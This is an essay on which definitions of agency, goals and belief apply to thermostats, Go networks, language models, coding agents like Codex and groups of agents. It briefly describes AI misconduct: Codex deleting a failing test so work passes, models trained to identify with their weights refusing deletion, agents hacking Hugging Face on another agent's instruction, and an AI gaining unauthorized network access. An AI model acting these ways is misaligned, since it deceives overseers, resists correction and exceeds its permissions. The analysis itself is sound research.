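# Which AI systems count as agents, goal-directed systems or believers under which definitions

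## The question and seven systems to test definitions on

An agent is, roughly, something that acts, usually in pursuit of a goal. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and computer scientists all use the word, but they have never agreed on a more exact definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition and declines to pick one. "Goal" and "belief" also lack agreed definitions. So whether an AI system is an agent, has goals or believes things depends on the definition used, and definitions range from those that include a thermostat to those that exclude every machine now running.

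Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding program, which runs on a programmer's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works. The program puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to a language model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before a final message ends the turn. Often the main product is the changed code on the user's disk, and the message only reports it.

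The software developer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent" on his blog, settled in October 2025 on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Codex fits that definition exactly. Later that month he discussed an interview in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared an agent to an employee or intern. The Codex and Claude Code of the time did not meet that standard, partly because nobody could tell them something once and have them remember it. Willison recognized that he and Karpathy were using different definitions.

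Karpathy's standard concerns performance, so better software can meet it. Better performance would not meet the standard in Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which requires a genuine agent to have states that are about something regardless of how people interpret them, and to own its outputs as commitments. Keshet argues that language models only map inputs to probable outputs, so none qualifies. Putting one in a loop with tools would not seem to change that.

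### What hangs on the answer

The answer matters for safety because it bears on which systems could escape human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces that danger to a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the ability to act in the world. According to the paper, removing any one of the three would remove most of the risk. An engineer who relies on this argument has to know whether a system lacks goals. Those goals do not always come from a human operator. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, rather than a human, supplied it.

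Liability is harder, because the law uses the word "agent" in its own way. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists, so a programmer who calls Codex an agent hasn't settled who is liable when it deletes a database. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, ties responsibility to a mandate, a revocable authorization to act for someone. The person who gave the mandate is responsible for the system's behaviour while it holds, and the owner is responsible if there is no mandate. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats free will as the relevant precondition for the system itself to be responsible. He says free will consists of intentional agency, alternative courses of action, and control over which of them happens, so on his view a system that isn't an agent can't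 be responsible.

The welfare question depends more on desires and beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that, among existing AI systems, the case for wellbeing is strongest for those that place a language model in a larger architecture, with files that record beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language. Much then depends on whether a line in such a file is a desire or only describes one. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists desires and "robust agency" (pursuing goals using capacities such as reflection) among the possible grounds for welfare in a system without experiences. But *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Fanciullo disputes extending the leading welfare theories to current language agents, and that Veit holds that only sentient beings have welfare. If Veit is right, we could prove that Codex is an agent without learning anything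 about whether it can be harmed.

### Three labels

An agent acts, a goal-directed system favours some outcomes over others, and a believer represents how things are. On List's workable definitions, beliefs represent what things are like, while desires represent a state to bring about or rank such states.

A system can qualify as an agent, a goal-directed system or a believer without qualifying as the other two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would build causal theories from observations and use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. It would have many apparent beliefs but no preference among outcomes. The same paper counts a classifier as having a preference if its designers artificially gave one class twice the weight of another. Such a classifier is goal-directed in a weak sense, but it only attaches labels,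 and few people would call it an agent. The textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, which Willison quotes, defines an agent as "something that acts in an environment". A thermostat meets this definition, which mentions neither goals nor beliefs.

Other authors define "agent" in terms of goals and beliefs. List's intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires, so anything List counts as an agent is also a goal-directed system and a believer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes agency to a system to the extent that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals and that the system adapts robustly in pursuit of coherent goals. So if a system is an agent under Poole and Mackworth's definition, we can't safely infer that it has beliefs, as we could if it were an agent under List's.

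### The seven systems

Seven systems, from very simple to fairly elaborate, are enough to separate the main definitions.

A **thermostat** turns on the heat when the temperature reading falls below a set point. It has a policy, which is a rule (possibly random) for turning what a system observes into what it does. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call this policy reactive because it depends only on the current reading. The thermostat's designer knew how heating warms a room and built it accordingly, but the device itself has no model of that process.

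**AlphaGo's policy network** comes from the Go program that Silver, Huang and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). Given a board position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs improve by some measure. Silver and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human experts on 30 million positions, then trained a copy of it to beat earlier versions of itself, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Without any look-ahead search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The test case is this copy after training, when its parameters no longer change, which is called a frozen policy. The scores of +1 and −1 make up a utility function, which gives each outcome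 a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The training procedure used that function, but the frozen network no longer receives any score, so it is hard to say whether it still has the goal of winning.

A **driverless car** continually estimates its own state and surroundings, and models how steering and braking will change its position and speed. The passenger names a destination, and the car makes every decision along the way. Chai and Railton (2025) stress in *Agency in Humans and AI* that these include split-second decisions that leave no time to consult a human.

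A **plain language model** is a network trained only to continue text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Drawing one token after another from these probabilities produces a continuation. The model has no tools and no settled character, and it will continue any kind of text, such as a sermon or a shopping list.

A **chat assistant** starts as a plain language model. Its developers train it further on instructions and human feedback until it consistently answers as a helpful assistant. In its basic form it has no tools and affects the world only through the person who reads its answers.

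A **coding agent**, such as Codex, is a language-model agent, meaning a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it use tools and see the results. This program, called the scaffold (Bolin's word is "harness"), supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. Claude Code has the same general design; Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In Codex, each request to the model is stateless, which matters a good deal for classification. The scaffold therefore resends the conversation so far with every call, or a condensed version once the conversation grows too long.

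The last case is a **group of cooperating language-model agents**. In Anthropic's research system, as Willison describes it, a lead agent plans the work, saves the plan to memory and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Chai and Railton allow that an organized group of agents can itself be capable of agency, so the group may count as an additional agent.

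### Extension, and why the definitions form no ladder

The extension of a definition is the set of systems that meet it. Adding a condition to a definition can't enlarge its extension. If E(A) is the set of systems that meet condition A, then the systems that meet both A and B form the intersection E(A) ∩ E(B), which is a subset of E(A). The intersection equals E(A) if every system that meets A also meets B.

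Miehling and colleagues' definition of "functional agency" shows how adding conditions shrinks the set of agents. A system must generate actions toward some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The thermostat meets the first condition in the simplest possible way, but it has no model of outcomes and can't adapt, so it doesn't qualify. The driverless car meets all three conditions. When definitions are nested like this, a system that meets the stricter one also meets the looser one, so it doesn't need to be tested against both.

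Not all definitions line up like this, because rival authors add different conditions. *Transforming Agency* (2024) sets out an account by Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent regulates its exchange with its environment so as to sustain itself. A standard example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves agency for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the best. It expressly sets aside the looser sense in which a cell is "agent-like". Neither definition covers everything the other does: the bacterium sustains itself but doesn't deliberate, while a driverless car that weighs one manoeuvre against another plausibly deliberates but does nothing to produce or repair its own body.

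Definitions that use the same term can still classify a system differently. *The AI Agent Index* calls a system goal-directed if it acts as if in pursuit of a particular objective, and a thermostat arguably does. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, also requires goal-directed behaviour, but defines it as multi-step planning toward goals that adapt to the environment, which rules the thermostat out. Chai and Railton describe each system by a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, rather than placing it on a single scale. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room ranks higher on learning than the frozen Go network.

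The definitions can still be roughly ordered by how much they require. The least demanding require only feedback, in which a system senses, acts and corrects. Others credit a system with a goal if the goal predicts its behaviour. This idea has roots in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. More demanding definitions require that the system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Still stricter ones require planning inside the system, then beliefs and desires proper, and finally goals of the system's own, not given to it by a designer or user. Legal and commercial definitions do not follow this order, since their drafters have other purposes.

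### Steps of a classification

Anyone classifying a system has five things to do, and Codex shows why none of them is a formality.

1. Fix the unit. One of Bent's minimum requirements is an awareness of the environment's state that persists between interactions. The language model inside Codex fails, because it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The model together with its scaffold has a much better claim, because the scaffold carries the history forward. (The boundary is one of several prior choices that make up a reference frame.)

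2. Choose the definition for the purpose. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* adopts a demanding definition because its subject is the kind of deliberation that humans engage in. Someone deciding whether Codex needs a restricted account on a company's servers has no use for that, and should care more about what it can change without a human's approval.

3. Run the test that the definition calls for. Depending on the definition, this may mean watching behaviour, changing the environment to see whether the system adapts, or examining what goes on inside it. An architecture diagram is seldom enough: Bent warns that two systems with similar designs can fall on different sides of the line because of details of implementation.

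4. Set the threshold, the point on a graded scale from which a system counts as in. *The AI Agent Index* looks for its properties "to some significant degree", and two careful people could read that differently.

5. Report the choices along with the verdict. "Codex is an agent" tells a reader very little. "Codex, taken as model plus scaffold, is an agent on Willison's definition" is a claim that somebody else can check, and one that Karpathy could have accepted in October 2025 without changing his mind about anything.

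## Deciding what exactly is being classified

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a failing test, and Codex deletes the test. Before asking whether an agent did this and what its goal was, we have to say what "Codex" refers to. The name could refer to at least five things, and they don't all meet the same definitions.

The weights, the trained parameters of the network, are a very large file of numbers. A stored file doesn't act, so the weights fail even Poole and Mackworth's definition of an agent. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports his reasons for ruling out the model itself: it is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies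 too much between contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to fit. Still, the weights are a good place to look for knowledge, since every conversation draws on what the network learned in training.

One running conversation is a better candidate for having a plan. It doesn't correspond to any one machine, because different data centres may process successive steps. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* relays Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and persistent although many servers implement it. A conversation also involves more than its transcript, because the network stores intermediate results for each token and uses them at later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin describe a case in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before the first word of the new line and then steered the line towards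 that ending. If the service had switched to another model halfway through, the new model would have had to process the transcript from the start and might have aimed at a different ending. Chalmers would still count the whole thread as one individual, whereas Beckmann and Butlin would count two.

Only the model with its scaffold can delete the test. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) lists the parts of such a system, and some of them, like the prompt describing the agent and the memory logs, can stay in place when the model is replaced. A company could replace every parameter overnight, and the programmer might still seem to be dealing with the same assistant.

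The fourth candidate is the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes the network from "the Assistant", the character whose replies the network predicts. "Codex wanted the tests to pass" is most naturally read as a claim about this character, though the character can't access files without the scaffold.

Finally, several copies of Codex may work on a large job. One copy might report that the test is obsolete, and another might delete it for that reason. No single copy had both the reason and the means, so the deletion seems attributable only to the group.

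Asking Codex what it means by "I" wouldn't settle the matter, because the answer can come from training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues that identified "I" with the weights, the running process, the model family, the objective or the preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes. After training, models that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete them 45 percentage points more often than before. When told of an identical deployment elsewhere, these models called it "me" in 70% of responses, while models that identified with the running process never did. They also accepted shutdown more often than the original models if an identical deployment would take over (74% against 47%). These models were mostly protecting their weights, though their refusals alone might have suggested a general drive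 for self-preservation.

### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that measuring agency always requires choices of this kind. They begin with four conditions, drawn largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Each condition requires a prior choice, and the four choices make up a reference frame.

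The first step is to decide where the system's boundary lies. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick counts as part of the person holding it for some activities and not for others. Similarly, a thermostat's boundary might enclose just the sensor and switch, or the furnace too. In an example from Jiang, the agent could include every layer of a neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. If the early layers belong to the environment, the agent observes their output rather than the raw image. Two images that produce the same output then count as one observation, which may change the best available policy. If we draw a language model's boundary to exclude the random step that picks each token, the network inside that boundary never selects anything.

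The second condition needs a choice of causal variables. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its own movement, whereas a bird flapping its wings is. To draw this distinction systematically, Kenton and colleagues used causal models, which represent what influences what, and acknowledged that whether an agent shows up depends on the variables in the model. For a thermostat, we could include only the room temperature and the heating, or add the person who turns the dial. (Whether to include the process that trained a network is a choice of the same sort.)

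Goals are harder, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. More generally, if the reward R(s, a) is 0 for every situation s and action a, then every policy earns zero and is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with this "goal". To separate meaningful goals from empty ones, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help us predict behaviour.

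The last standard is adaptation. A thermostat turns the heat on at 17° and off at 22°. It adapts if any change of output in response to input counts as adaptation. On a stricter standard it doesn't adapt, because it follows one fixed rule and always responds to the same reading in the same way. AlphaGo's frozen policy network likewise adapts on the first standard but not on the stricter one.

In symbols, once we have drawn a boundary B,

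Agent(B) = Source(B, V) ∧ Goal(B, P) ∧ Adapts(B, R),

where V is the set of causal variables, P the principle for goals, R the standard of adaptation, and ∧ means "and". Changing R alone can turn the thermostat from an agent into a non-agent. Abel and colleagues present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

### Arbitrary, or relative like velocity?

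Abel and colleagues call these commitments "arbitrary". Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself".

We choose the standard for adaptation, but whether a device meets it is a matter of fact. Velocity also depends on a choice, the reference frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Similarly, if we count any change of output as adaptation, a working thermostat adapts and a stuck one doesn't, whoever is observing them.

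The comparison with physics is limited because physics has a rule for converting one velocity into the other, and agency has no such rule. Knowing that a network is an agent with its early layers included tells us little about whether it is one without them. Also, all steadily moving frames are equally good in physics, whereas some frames for agency are plainly bad. Abel and colleagues mention that a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock, but assigning it that goal predicts nothing new about it. The existence of bad frames seems to me a reason to drop the word "arbitrary".

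A verdict can depend on a choice even when there are good reasons to choose one way. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest selecting frames by their predictive power, but they leave open which selection principles are defensible.

A verdict on whether a system is an agent can require a frame without changing from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues show that verdicts vary with the frame in many cases, but this doesn't rule out systems that get the same verdict on every sensible frame. If Codex with its scaffold counts as an agent whichever reasonable variables and standards we pick, its agency is objective enough for most purposes.

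The four choices also differ in kind. Choosing a boundary means choosing an object, and different objects have different properties. A car weighs more with its passengers, but that doesn't make weight depend on perspective. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three conditions also depend on choices. But deciding what counts as adaptation looks like deciding what "adaptation" means, which is again dependence on a definition. The choice of causal variables is the closest parallel to velocity, because the object and the definition stay fixed and only the description changes.

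Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at mechanisms, and require that a system's way of processing information change with its own past activity. They don't have to interpret goals, but they still have to decide where the system's boundary lies, which they admit is fuzzy for systems nested inside other systems. A network with frozen weights fails their test on its own, but might pass when combined with a scaffold that rewrites its instructions after each failure.

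### Simulators and the characters they produce

*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes the most influential proposal about what to classify in language models: the network produces agents but isn't one itself. On this view, a network that has learned only to predict text resembles the laws of physics, and the characters in its text ("simulacra") resemble things that obey those laws. The same network can produce characters with opposite goals, just as the same laws govern people with opposite goals, as well as rocks. This view separates the trained policy from the agent, whereas in earlier AI systems they were usually the same thing.

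According to janus, an agent whose goal was to predict text should try to make its text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Predictive training encourages neither behavior, because the network only ever predicts the next token of existing documents and its own output has no consequences for it. Calling the network such an agent, a role-player behind the roles, therefore adds an extra hypothesis, and janus saw no evidence for it. Murray Shanahan and colleagues defended a related role-play view in 2023, and Shanahan has also considered systems that play a whole distribution of characters at once.

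The argument works well for a plain language model but is weaker for chat assistants and coding agents, because their developers go on to reward some outputs over others. Marks and colleagues describe the remaining possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system, and all the agency belongs to the characters running on it. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might select characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has.

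The evidence is mixed. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as part of a data file, much as a plain language model would. This is evidence against a strong shoggoth view. In another test, a user in the text flipped a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the plain model it came from usually gave each result about even odds. A neutral simulator of users would not favor heads, so some of the Assistant's preferences apparently affect text outside the Assistant's own lines, where someone who classifies only the character could miss them.

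Others doubt that there is a lasting character to classify. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls it an illusion, since separate processing events, often in different places, produce the successive replies. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, answer that the character exists in the conversation, not inside any one network. They contrast it with a queen in Dungeons and Dragons. We needn't count the queen as an extra mind, because the player's mind explains everything the queen does, including when the player drops the role. Keeling and Street think the Assistant has no such player, so we need the character's own beliefs and desires to predict the conversation. The coin flips give some reason to doubt that inference.

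They also contrast the Assistant with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Users who disagree about whether the Assistant will refuse a request can make the request and find out, whereas castaways who disagreed about Wilson's moods would have no way to check. This also answers Kagan and colleagues, because it shows that anyone can check whether a description made from a perspective is wrong. The contrast supports the claim that the Assistant really has beliefs and desires only if, as Dennett holds, successful prediction is enough for having them. Keeling and Street assume this view for the sake of argument.

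There is also physical evidence for characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks the default Assistant, and reports that models can drift away from it in some ordinary conversations. Beckmann and Butlin studied a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited only the stored results from its earlier replies. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always answered that it was a language model. If the character is what we classify, a conversation that drifts like this contains two individuals, one after the other. Beckmann and Butlin take that option seriously but concede that the second character's access to everything the first one stored counts against it. Phineas Gage, the railroad worker whose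 personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain, also kept his memories, and we count him as one person.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics and leaving out phenomenology. That criticism is fair if the question is what it is like to be, or to meet, such an entity. But to decide whether something keeps a goal from one step to the next, we need the mechanics.

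### When a group is one unit

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude app that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection. The copies work with models from other companies, and in the process an AI gains unauthorized access to a defence contractor's network. Are the Claudes one agent or eighteen?

Some legal purposes require only tracing each action to a responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. Deterring the AI systems themselves requires "thick" identity, which sorts them into lasting units with coherent goals, because a penalty deters only if it sets back the goals of whatever did the harm. Shared weights don't reliably identify these units, since identical copies can have different tasks and memories, while models from rival companies can work towards the same goal.

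Keeling and Street are reluctant to count unnecessary minds, which suggests treating a group as an agent if doing so predicts something that a description of its members leaves out. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent's saved plan explains why each subagent searches where it does, and the plan survives after the subagents finish. Treating seven copies that answer seven unrelated customers as one agent explains nothing. Arbel and colleagues expect many cases to be less clear-cut, and propose that the law create the units through corporations that humans own and AIs run. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that share their goals.

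### A checklist for stating the unit

- List what is inside the boundary: the model and its version, the standing instructions, the tools, the memory files. Say whether the step that picks tokens is included.
- Give the time span, which may be one call, one conversation or a whole deployment, and say whether the unit survives a change of model.
- Say whether the goals and beliefs in question are supposed to belong to the network, the character or the whole system.
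- If there are copies, say whether each one counts, the group counts, or both, and what memory and goals they share.
- Redraw the boundary once, in some other reasonable way, and run the test again. If the verdict changes, report both results.

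## Definitions that ask only for sensing, acting and feedback

The least demanding definitions concern only what a system senses, what it does, and whether it gets feedback from its actions. A basic thermostat meets four of six well-known definitions of this kind.

### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay set out to define purpose using only a thing's inputs and outputs.

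Their test has three steps. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone doesn't, and neither does a soaring bird, which only steers energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if the object's remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour along the way. Engineers call this negative feedback because it reduces the distance instead of adding to it.

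A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no particular final condition. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful, but it doesn't meet the definition either, because it is over too fast for feedback to correct it.

A thermostat set to 20° in a room at 17° turns the heat on because of the 3° gap and turns it off when the gap closes, so its behaviour is purposeful and teleological. It is active only if we count the furnace as part of the device, because the sensor and switch just direct the furnace's energy, as the bird directs the wind's. A coding agent can use the number of failing tests as the thermostat uses the temperature gap. A plain language model is more like the clock, because its text is orderly but it doesn't correct towards any particular final text.

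*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) considers a whole physical system rather than a separate object. An optimising system tends to move from any of a broad range of configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections is an example, because it still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a capped bottle of water, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

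For the thermostat, the system is the device, the furnace and the house. In winter the basin might be every indoor temperature from 5° to 30°, and the target a narrow band around 20°. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature drops and then recovers, so this counts as an optimising system. It is also what Flint calls retargetable, because turning the dial changes the target. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley can't easily be retargeted, but the ball and valley together are still an optimising system, as is a growing tree.

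Flint says that a network that identifies faces in a single pass is not an optimising system. AlphaGo's policy network also works in a single pass, but the system made up of the network, the board and a weaker opponent tends towards positions where the network has won. It does so from many starting points and despite unexpected moves by the opponent. The plain language model has no comparable target, so if we insert a sentence about fishing into a half-written sermon, the rest may well turn to fishing.

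### Perceiving, acting and affecting what comes next

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) counts as an agent anything we can view as perceiving an environment with sensors and acting on it with effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that if the environment is simply whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. All seven test systems then pass. Russell and Norvig might not have minded, since they called the notion "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". (Bent credits the same textbook with a longer list that includes persistence, adaptation and the pursuit of goals, so "an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense" can mean two different things.)

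Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. A thermostat meets each of their conditions:

- It is situated in an environment and part of it, because it hangs on the wall of the room.
- It senses that environment by measuring the temperature.
- It acts on the environment by switching the heat.
- It does this over time, perhaps all winter.
- It pursues its own agenda, which is to keep the room at 20°. A designer gave it that goal, but Franklin and Graesser accept designed-in goals.
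- Its actions affect what it senses later, since the heat reaches the sensor.

Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, a payroll program is not an agent, because the payslips it produces don't normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then stops until someone runs it again. A spell checker run on a finished document typically fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as a person types might pass. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment. A robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark, because it can't sense anything there.

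### Whether a language model senses what it writes

Whether a plain language model counts as an agent depends mainly on the last condition. Each sampled token joins the text that the model processes next, so the model's output does affect its later input. The other conditions are too weak to rule the model out. If keeping a room at 20° is an agenda, continuing a text plausibly is one too, and writing a long document takes time. The answer therefore depends on whether the text is an environment that the model acts on and then senses.

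A room can change without the thermostat doing anything, for example when someone opens a window, but once a plain model has started writing, the text changes only when the model adds to it. This is like writing down a carried digit during a long addition and looking at it a moment later, which few people would call acting on an environment. Bent also requires a lasting, measurable effect on the environment, and denies that basic chatbots have one.

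Suppose we draw the boundary around a language model's network alone and leave the sampling step outside. The network might give "harbour" a probability of 40% and "port" 30%, and only the next input shows which one the sampling step picked. That input gives the network information about something outside it, so the network meets the definition, though barely. If we also put the sampling step and the text inside the boundary, nothing outside changes, and the system doesn't meet the definition. The second boundary seems better to me, because people who ask whether a language model is an agent usually want to know what it can do to the rest of the world.

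A chat assistant doesn't raise this difficulty. If it asks which city the user is flying from, its question prompts an answer that gives it new information. The coding agent is an even clearer case, because it later reads the files it edits.

### Initiative and changeable rules

*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) describes a "weak notion" of agency with four properties: autonomy, reactivity, social ability and pro-activeness. A thermostat has only the first two. It is autonomous because it works without direct intervention and has some control over its own actions, and it is reactive because it responds promptly to changes in its environment. It lacks social ability because it doesn't interact with other agents or people through some kind of communication language, and it lacks pro-activeness because it only responds and never takes the initiative. A coding agent has all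 four properties. If someone asks it to fix one bug, it may search other files and write a new test without further instruction. A chat assistant has social ability, but in its basic form it waits for the user to speak, so on a strict reading it isn't pro-active.

The stronger notion also requires that people conceive of the system, or build it, using concepts normally applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers add emotions. Since conceiving of the system this way is enough, it might qualify because of how its designers think about it, regardless of how it works internally. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge this problem and cite Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch. We can coherently describe the switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current when it believes we want it to, but the description "does not buy us anything", since we have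 a simpler mechanical one.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, say that AI researchers inherited only the weak notion of agency, mainly autonomy and goal-directedness, and that this is too little. A robot can be highly autonomous on an orderly factory floor but not in a chaotic public space, so a single rating can't describe its autonomy. They also doubt that we can always separate reactivity from pro-activeness. When a thermostat with a timer turns on the heat at six in the morning, for example, it could be taking the initiative or responding to its clock.

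Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, make agency relative to a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer considers. At a given level, an agent must have interactivity (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which its state changes). A basic thermostat has only interactivity. If we observe just the temperature and the heater, a thermostat with a timer also has autonomy, because it turns the heater on with no visible stimulus. If we observe the clock too, it lacks autonomy, because every change has a stimulus. Similarly, a thermostat that learns when people come home seems to change its rule, but an engineer who can see the program may find one fixed rule that uses stored data.

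Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus also meet these three conditions. The argument is part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to humans or other organisms. Franklin and Graesser would probably count the tentacles as agents, because they allow one agent to contain others. Their program Sumpy, which maintains a file system, has four parts: one wanders through the file system, one compresses files, one backs them up, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the system is busy. Each part senses and acts for itself, so Sumpy is both one agent and a group of four. By the same reasoning, a group of cooperating language-model agents is also one agent.

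If we count the furnace as part of the thermostat, and the sampling step and text as part of the plain language model, the six definitions give these verdicts:

| System | Purpose by feedback (1943) | Perceives and acts (1995) | Agenda and later sensing (1996) | Weak notion (1995) | Interactive, autonomous, adaptable (2004) | Optimising system (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, with the house |
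| AlphaGo's policy network | Arguably, during a game | Yes | Yes, during a game | No | No | Yes, with board and weaker opponent |
| Driverless car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If its rules change as it drives | Yes |
| Plain language model | No | Yes | No | No | Depends on the level | No |
| Chat assistant | If the user corrects it | Yes | Yes, during a conversation | No | Depends on the level | Only with the user |
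| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the level | Yes |
| Group of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the level | Yes |

### Whether a label that fits thermostats is any use

We learn very little from hearing that a system is an agent if thermostats are agents too. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful, and suggest adding properties such as learning or mobility to define smaller classes. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, raises a similar problem for definitions like Flint's. Such definitions include extremely simple systems, whereas most people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive.

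Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* describes agents ranging from a simple thermostat to society itself, and calls an agent "purposive" if it prefers some states of the world and acts to bring them about. A thermostat has preferences embedded in it, they say, though it arguably doesn't know them. Treating an agent as purposive is a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the task. It may help to model a drug-sniffing dog as purposive, while another dog can simply be part of the environment. On this view, the label "agent" isn't meant to be informative. The information is in the model we then build, and we can drop a purposive model that doesn't help.

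That answer works well for someone building a model but poorly for a company that wants to give every agent a restricted account, because the company needs a label that excludes most devices.

The objection is also too sweeping for the definitions that require feedback. They exclude clocks, payroll programs and bottle caps, and they are useful to operators because a system that meets them may undo interference. For example, if someone deletes a file that Codex needs for its task, Codex may well write it again.

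### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues share the intuition that a thermostat isn't an agent, and they try to raise the floor by classifying how systems transform information. In Class I, the output R at time t is the input I multiplied by a gain α, plus random noise ε:

R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t)

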